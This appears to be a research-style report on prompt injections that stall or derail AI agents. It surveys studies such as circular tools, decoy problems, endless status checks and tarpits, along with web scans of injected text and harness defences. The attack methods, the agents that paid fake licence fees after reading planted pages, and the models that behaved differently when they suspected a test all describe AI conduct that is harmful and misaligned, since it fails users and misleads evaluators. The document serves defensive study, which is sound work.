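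Cleaning saved history can protect later runs. The Wikipedia agent Tom apparently kept failing until its operator cleared the saved context. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic says it expects checks of an agent's memory and project files at startup to become more common. Two of the company's products can also inspect tool results before they reach the model, but Anthropic gives no figures for how often this catches planted text. Deleting too much can also cause problems, as Zhang, Xia and colleagues found when they removed old tool results that later steps needed. A harness that recorded the source of every saved item could delete only what came from a suspect page.

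When a run ends without an answer, the harness should treat it as a failure that needs investigating. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends using a separate name for each way a run can end and never counting an error as success. For the vacuum cleaner task, the names might be "finished", "refused", "out of budget" and "no progress". The recommendation doesn't come from an experiment, but it takes almost no work to follow.

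The harness can also hand a stalled task to a person. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works against disruption, and experience with permission requests is discouraging. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the number grew. A person is more likely to make a useful decision if the agent rarely interrupts them and they can see the page it was reading and the work it has completed. An attacker who can stall many runs could still send that person too many requests to review, so the harness should group failures that involve the same page and ask about them once.

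## How far the test results carry over to deployed agents

Most of what researchers know about disruption comes from tests they designed themselves, often with simulated tools and with models that companies have since replaced. The table compares the main attacks. A dash means no limit on the whole run is known.

| Case | Attacker's access | Entry point | Tools | Newest models tested | What counted as success | Limit on the run | Effect outside a study |
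|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to repeat (Zhang, Tan and colleagues) | Writes in a request, email or file | User request, retrieved content | Mostly simulated | GPT-4, Claude 2 | The task fails | – | None known |
| False progress signals (Xu and colleagues) | Plants text after up to 60 trial runs | Retrieved content, tool results | Simulated | GLM-5, Gemini 3 Pro | Steps at least double | – | None known |
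| Decoy problems (Kumar and colleagues) | Edits a page or skill file | Retrieved content, skill files | None for most questions, working coding agents for some | Claude Fable 5 | More reasoning, correct answer | – | None known |
| Trigger and slow page (Li and colleagues) | Plants a short text and runs a page | Retrieved content, agent's instructions | Simulated shop, email and computer agents | GPT-OSS-120B | Correct result, much later | – | None known |
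| Withheld result (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues) | Runs a tool server | Tool descriptions and results | Simulated | GLM-4.5-Air, Qwen3 32B | Agent goes through the stages and solves the task | 16,384 tokens per response | None known |
| Staged skill (Dong and Lu) | Gets a skill installed | Skill file | Real | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Higher token use and cost | – | None known |
| Circular tools (Lee and colleagues) | Gets several tools installed | Tool descriptions and results | Working coding agent | DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking | More tokens and time | 1,000 turns | None known |
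| Endless status check (Yu and colleagues) | Is a customer who adds a tool | User request, tool results | Simulated updates | Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.8-27B | More tool calls | 40 or 200 turns | None known |
| Pasted arithmetic (Cui and colleagues) | Writes the whole prompt | User request | None | DeepSeek-R1 | Empty answer | – | None known |
| Claude test string | Posts text that the agent reads | Retrieved content | Real | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Output stops | – | Probably, on a Wikipedia agent |
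| False tool results (Yang, Song and colleagues) | Controls a tool's answers | Tool results | Search and code tools with falsified results | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 | Agent uses the false answer | – | None known |
| Small pushes and false memories (Jiang and colleagues) | Plants several texts | Retrieved content, stored memory | Simulated | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash | A model judges that the attack worked | 5 to 20 turns per attack | None known |
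| Alarming text in malware (Zscaler, ESET) | Writes the file that a scanner reads | Retrieved content | Real malware | Claude Fable, in one informal test | Scanner refuses or stops | – | Real attempts, no confirmed effect |
| False warnings to robots (Steinberg and Gal) | Plays or inserts a short phrase | Audio transcript | Simulated | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano | Robot doesn't continue its task | Up to 4 turns | None known |
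| Spreading message (Zhou, Li and colleagues) | Reaches one agent in a team | Messages from other agents | None, agents only chatted | Models from 2024 or earlier | Agent does nothing else | – | None known |
| Traps for intruders (Pasquini and colleagues) | Owns the network under attack | Tool results | Real tools, practice machines | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Agent gets stuck or runs the defender's command | 30 rounds | None known |

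The Claude test string is the only attack in the table that probably stopped a working agent outside a study, and it no longer works. The comments in malware were real attempts to stop scanners, but nobody has shown that they succeeded.

### Where tests exaggerate harm and where they miss it

Tests with simulated tools tend to overstate how much text an attack makes an agent write. Dong and Lu's agents could run code and often generated the filler text with a short script, so they wrote far less than agents in the simulator had.

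Giving the attacker generous access also tends to make attacks look more effective in tests than they would be against deployed agents. LoopTrap can make repeated attempts and use feedback, which someone who plants text on a web page usually can't do.

Testing an agent without a call limit can exaggerate the cost of an attack and understate how often a deployed agent with a limit would fail. A run that reaches a correct answer after 200 calls in a test might be stopped after 30 in a product. The attack would then add much less cost, but the agent may not have produced an answer.

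Harm is also harder to detect in deployed agents. A researcher runs the same task with and without the planted text, so the extra steps stand out. The owner of a deployed agent sees only one run and doesn't know how long it would have taken without the planted text. Anthropic describes a similar problem with hijacking, in which a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send out data, but the log shows a successful, authorised call and gives an investigator no sign of the attack. A disrupted run may leave even less of a trace, because no data has gone missing and a few extra searches look like thorough work.

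The short list of known incidents is weak evidence that incidents are rare. Users who get no answer often try again instead of reporting the failure. Many laws require companies to report stolen personal data, but hardly anyone has to report a research task that never finished.

Models can also notice that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. These audits tested for misbehaviour by the model itself, not for injections, and cheema criticises the system card for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour. If a model is more wary of planted text when it suspects a test, injection tests will make it look safer than it is.

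### One encounter and many attempts

Security tests often count a case as a success for the attacker if at least one of several attempts works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 10\%$ and $k = 20$, this gives $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$, but the risk for an agent that reads the text once is still 10%.

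If 20 agents each open the planted page once, the text will affect two of them on average. An attacker who doesn't care whose agent breaks has an 88% chance of affecting at least one, while the owner of a single agent faces a 10% risk.

The success rate over many attempts is a poor guide to the risk of a single attempt, because real attempts aren't independent. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without added safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, that chance would have passed 98% by the 20th. Working backwards from the 78.6% as if they were independent would put the risk of a single attempt at about 0.8%, which is 23 times too low. Some of the test situations were probably easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so later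 attempts kept failing on the hard ones.

The same caution applies to LoopTrap's 86.3%. If all 60 attempts were independent, that would correspond to about 3% per attempt, but the success rate on the first attempt could be much higher.

The setting mattered even more than the number of attempts. With safeguards on, the attack success rate for the graphical interface was 57.1% after 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts on the same model failed, even without safeguards.

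### What the newest models' results measure

Nearly every experiment in the table used models older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026, and its system card, the developer's report on its safety tests, has a section on prompt injection in agents (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Results for slightly older Claude models suggest fast improvement.

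The Decoder reports attackers' success rates after 15 attempts in a test by the security company Gray Swan:

| Model | Success rate after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser tests. If those tests are a fair sample of what attackers would try, that result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic found that Opus 5's agent safety improved most in resistance to injections during coding, computer use and browsing. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect injections.

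According to VentureBeat, OpenAI and Google gave fewer such figures in their early 2026 system cards, so it is harder to say how GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 compare.

Resistance to injections in web pages doesn't extend to every route by which malicious instructions can reach an agent. On another Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. But Anthropic also describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Claude carried out the hidden theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. The instruction came from the user, so there was little basis for treating it as untrusted. In 2024, Zhang, Tan and colleagues likewise found that their instruction to repeat worked far better in the user's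 request than in an email.

Attackers can still steer current products through the content those products read. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports a demonstration of this in August 2026. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) doesn't expect developers to solve the problem permanently.

The published injection rates for Claude models measure how often attacks got an agent to do what the attacker wanted, not how often tasks stalled or the agent abandoned them. A model can do very well on one measure and badly on the other. Reco, a security vendor, gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 nearly identical safety scores in June 2026, but Fable 5 returned an empty response in 61% of cases, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 usually described the suspicious instruction and explained why it would not follow it. On the attacks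 Reco classes as operational disruption, Fable 5 returned nothing 37% of the time.

An empty response counts as a pass in a hijacking test, but in a harness that stops when the model replies without a tool call, it could end the user's task with no explanation. Reco's rates don't show how many legitimate tasks ended this way, because an empty reply to a purely malicious request doesn't interrupt one. Some empty replies may also have come from Anthropic's additional filters on Fable models rather than the model itself. Still, 61% is high enough that developers should report finished tasks alongside successful attacks.

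Resistance to injected instructions may also offer little protection against attacks that contain no instructions. Fable 5 still worked through Kumar and colleagues' decoys, and Opus 4.8 sometimes abandoned a correct answer in favor of a false search result in tests by Yang, Song and colleagues.

### How much injected text is on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. The pages belonged to only 285 of nearly 25 million hosts.

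Queries to two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections. Disruption was the most common aim. One injection can have several aims, so the numbers in this table add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Injections | Share of all injections |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system or degrade its output | 8,894 | 58% |
| Keep AI systems from using personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
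| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

Most of the disruptive texts are instructions to produce useless output, such as random numbers or an endlessly repeated phrase. They seem to be aimed mainly at programs that copy websites for AI companies, but a shopping agent that opens the same page reads the same text.

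Site operators had placed 81% of the injections in the main sample. Text added by visitors, such as comments, accounted for 1.8%, on 127 pages. A planted review on someone else's product page, as in the running example of the vacuum cleaner comparison, is therefore rare so far, at roughly one page in ten million. Sellers' own listings and job advertisements are more likely to contain injections, since content of that kind held nearly 18% of them.

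An agent would not see many of these texts. About half are in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, and a harness that passes on only the page's text leaves them out. But the scan could find only familiar phrases, so it would miss a Sudoku, a false exchange rate or a claim that a comparison needs more sources. It measures crude attacks well but probably misses most of the subtler ones.

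Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the texts by having 13 models summarise pages that contained them. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models did so in 4.2% of runs and closed-source models such as GPT in 0.6%. Plain text was the riskiest format, at 3.9% across all models, because it drops the signs that a passage was hidden on the page. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. Summarising one page is much simpler than a long task with tools, so these rates don't carry over directly to full agents.

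It is less clear how fast the problem is growing. Google scanned several versions of the same public web archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It describes most of what it found as unsophisticated, including many pranks and experiments. But one site steered AI readers to a page that sends an endless stream of text, apparently to waste their resources. Pasquini and colleagues built this kind of tarpit for intruders, whereas this one affects any agent that follows the link. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* also lists denial of service among the malicious aims that Google and the security company Forcepoint reported.

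Check Point reports a much steeper rise. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), the company's detections of indirect injections grew about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts it observed. That is more than a thousand times the share of pages in the web scan. The two shares are not directly comparable, because one prompt can contain several pages, emails and files. Check Point's detections may also include false alarms and customers' own security tests.

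Injections on the web are often older than this rise suggests. Khodayari and colleagues took pages that contained an injection in October 2025 and looked for them in an archive from a year earlier. Of the pages they found there, 66% already contained an injection.

The best-documented criminal campaigns were after money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two that Zscaler found. In one, a fake documentation page told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. Zscaler ran its own agent on the page using 26 different models, and 4 of them paid. In the other, a copy of a cryptocurrency service's website told agents to treat it as the real one. It fooled two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only when they had no trusted reference to the real site.

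### From a planted text to a failed task

The risk for a deployed agent is the product of three chances. The agent has to meet the planted text ($m$), the text has to affect it ($a$), and the effect has to get past the limits in the harness ($h$):

$$R = m \times a \times h$$

Suppose an agent opens 30 random web pages for a research task. If 8 in every million pages contain an injection, the agent meets one in about one task in 4,100. The table combines this with the 0.6% rate for closed-source models and an invented 50% chance of getting past the limits. It also covers the case where an attacker knows which page the agent has to read. For an older model, $a$ is close to the success rate of the best fixed texts Xu and colleagues tried, and for a more resistant model it is set at 2%.

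| Situation | Meets the text | Text affects the agent | Gets past the limits | Risk per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 random web pages | 0.024% | 0.6% | 50% | Less than 1 in a million |
| A page the agent has to read, older model | 100% | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| A page the agent has to read, resistant model | 100% | 2% | 50% | 1% |

The estimates are rough, but no plausible correction would eliminate the difference between the first row and the other two. Even with a resistant model, a targeted attack is more than 10,000 times as likely to succeed as a chance encounter. Whether anyone has a reason to plant text where a particular agent will read it matters more than which model the agent uses.

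Real agents don't open pages at random. Search results tend to favour the 10,000 most popular sites, where Khodayari and colleagues found fewer injections. Shopping sites and job listings were among the exceptions, with raised rates even near the top of the popularity ranking.

The chance of getting past the limits, $h$, depends on what the attacker wants. A spending cap stops an attack meant to run up a large bill. But if the attacker wants the task to fail, a cap that ends the run without an answer produces that failure, so $h$ is close to 100% unless the harness can recover.

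### Are ordinary limits enough?

People who take the laboratory results seriously can point out that these texts spread easily. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, and one of them, an order to repeat a fixed phrase forever, appears on 1,018 hosts. The texts now in circulation work badly, but if someone published one that reliably stalled a popular agent, site owners could copy it just as easily, and most of them already want to keep agents away.

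Longer tasks also increase exposure. An agent that opens 3,000 pages during a project has about a 2.4% chance of encountering at least one of the crude injections, compared with 0.024% for an agent that opens 30. Developers have also concentrated on defending against hijacking. A model trained to go silent at the first sign of an attack may be very hard to hijack but easy to stop, and its hijacking score would not show this weakness. Finally, the Wikipedia agent's operator reportedly needed twelve hours to trace the failures to one short string, which suggests that some harnesses are less prepared for disruption than their owners believe.

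A counterargument is that agents often fail without an attacker, so a usable product has to handle failure anyway. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, 654 of 5,200 runs ended in an error, which the researchers attribute to pages that were too long. Such errors were eight times as common as runs in which the model followed an injection. A harness that can skip an overlong page and continue would need little change to skip a page that stalls the agent.

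Disruption also earns an attacker little, so someone who can steer an agent will usually go after a payment or a password instead, as in Zscaler's two cases. A spending limit caps the loss whatever its cause, and the loss is shrinking as token prices fall. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, down from the $50 that Kumar and colleagues gave for Fable 5. At the new price, 3,900 tokens of reasoning with a decoy in the context cost about 16 cents. Users can also stop a disrupted agent if they are watching it. According to Anthropic, experienced users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often.

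Limits on steps and spending can prevent excessive bills and endless runs. They help less with unfinished work, because a limit ends a run without completing the task. Chen and colleagues found that limits without recovery prevented more tasks from being finished than the attack did. Limits also don't protect against wrong results, since they can't detect errors such as a false exchange rate.

A spending limit and a second try are probably enough for someone whose agent compares vacuum cleaners on popular websites. But when a company's agents read bids, job applications or legal filings, the people who write those documents have a stake in what the agents do. The company should therefore plant harmless test passages in its own documents and count how many tasks the agents still finish correctly.
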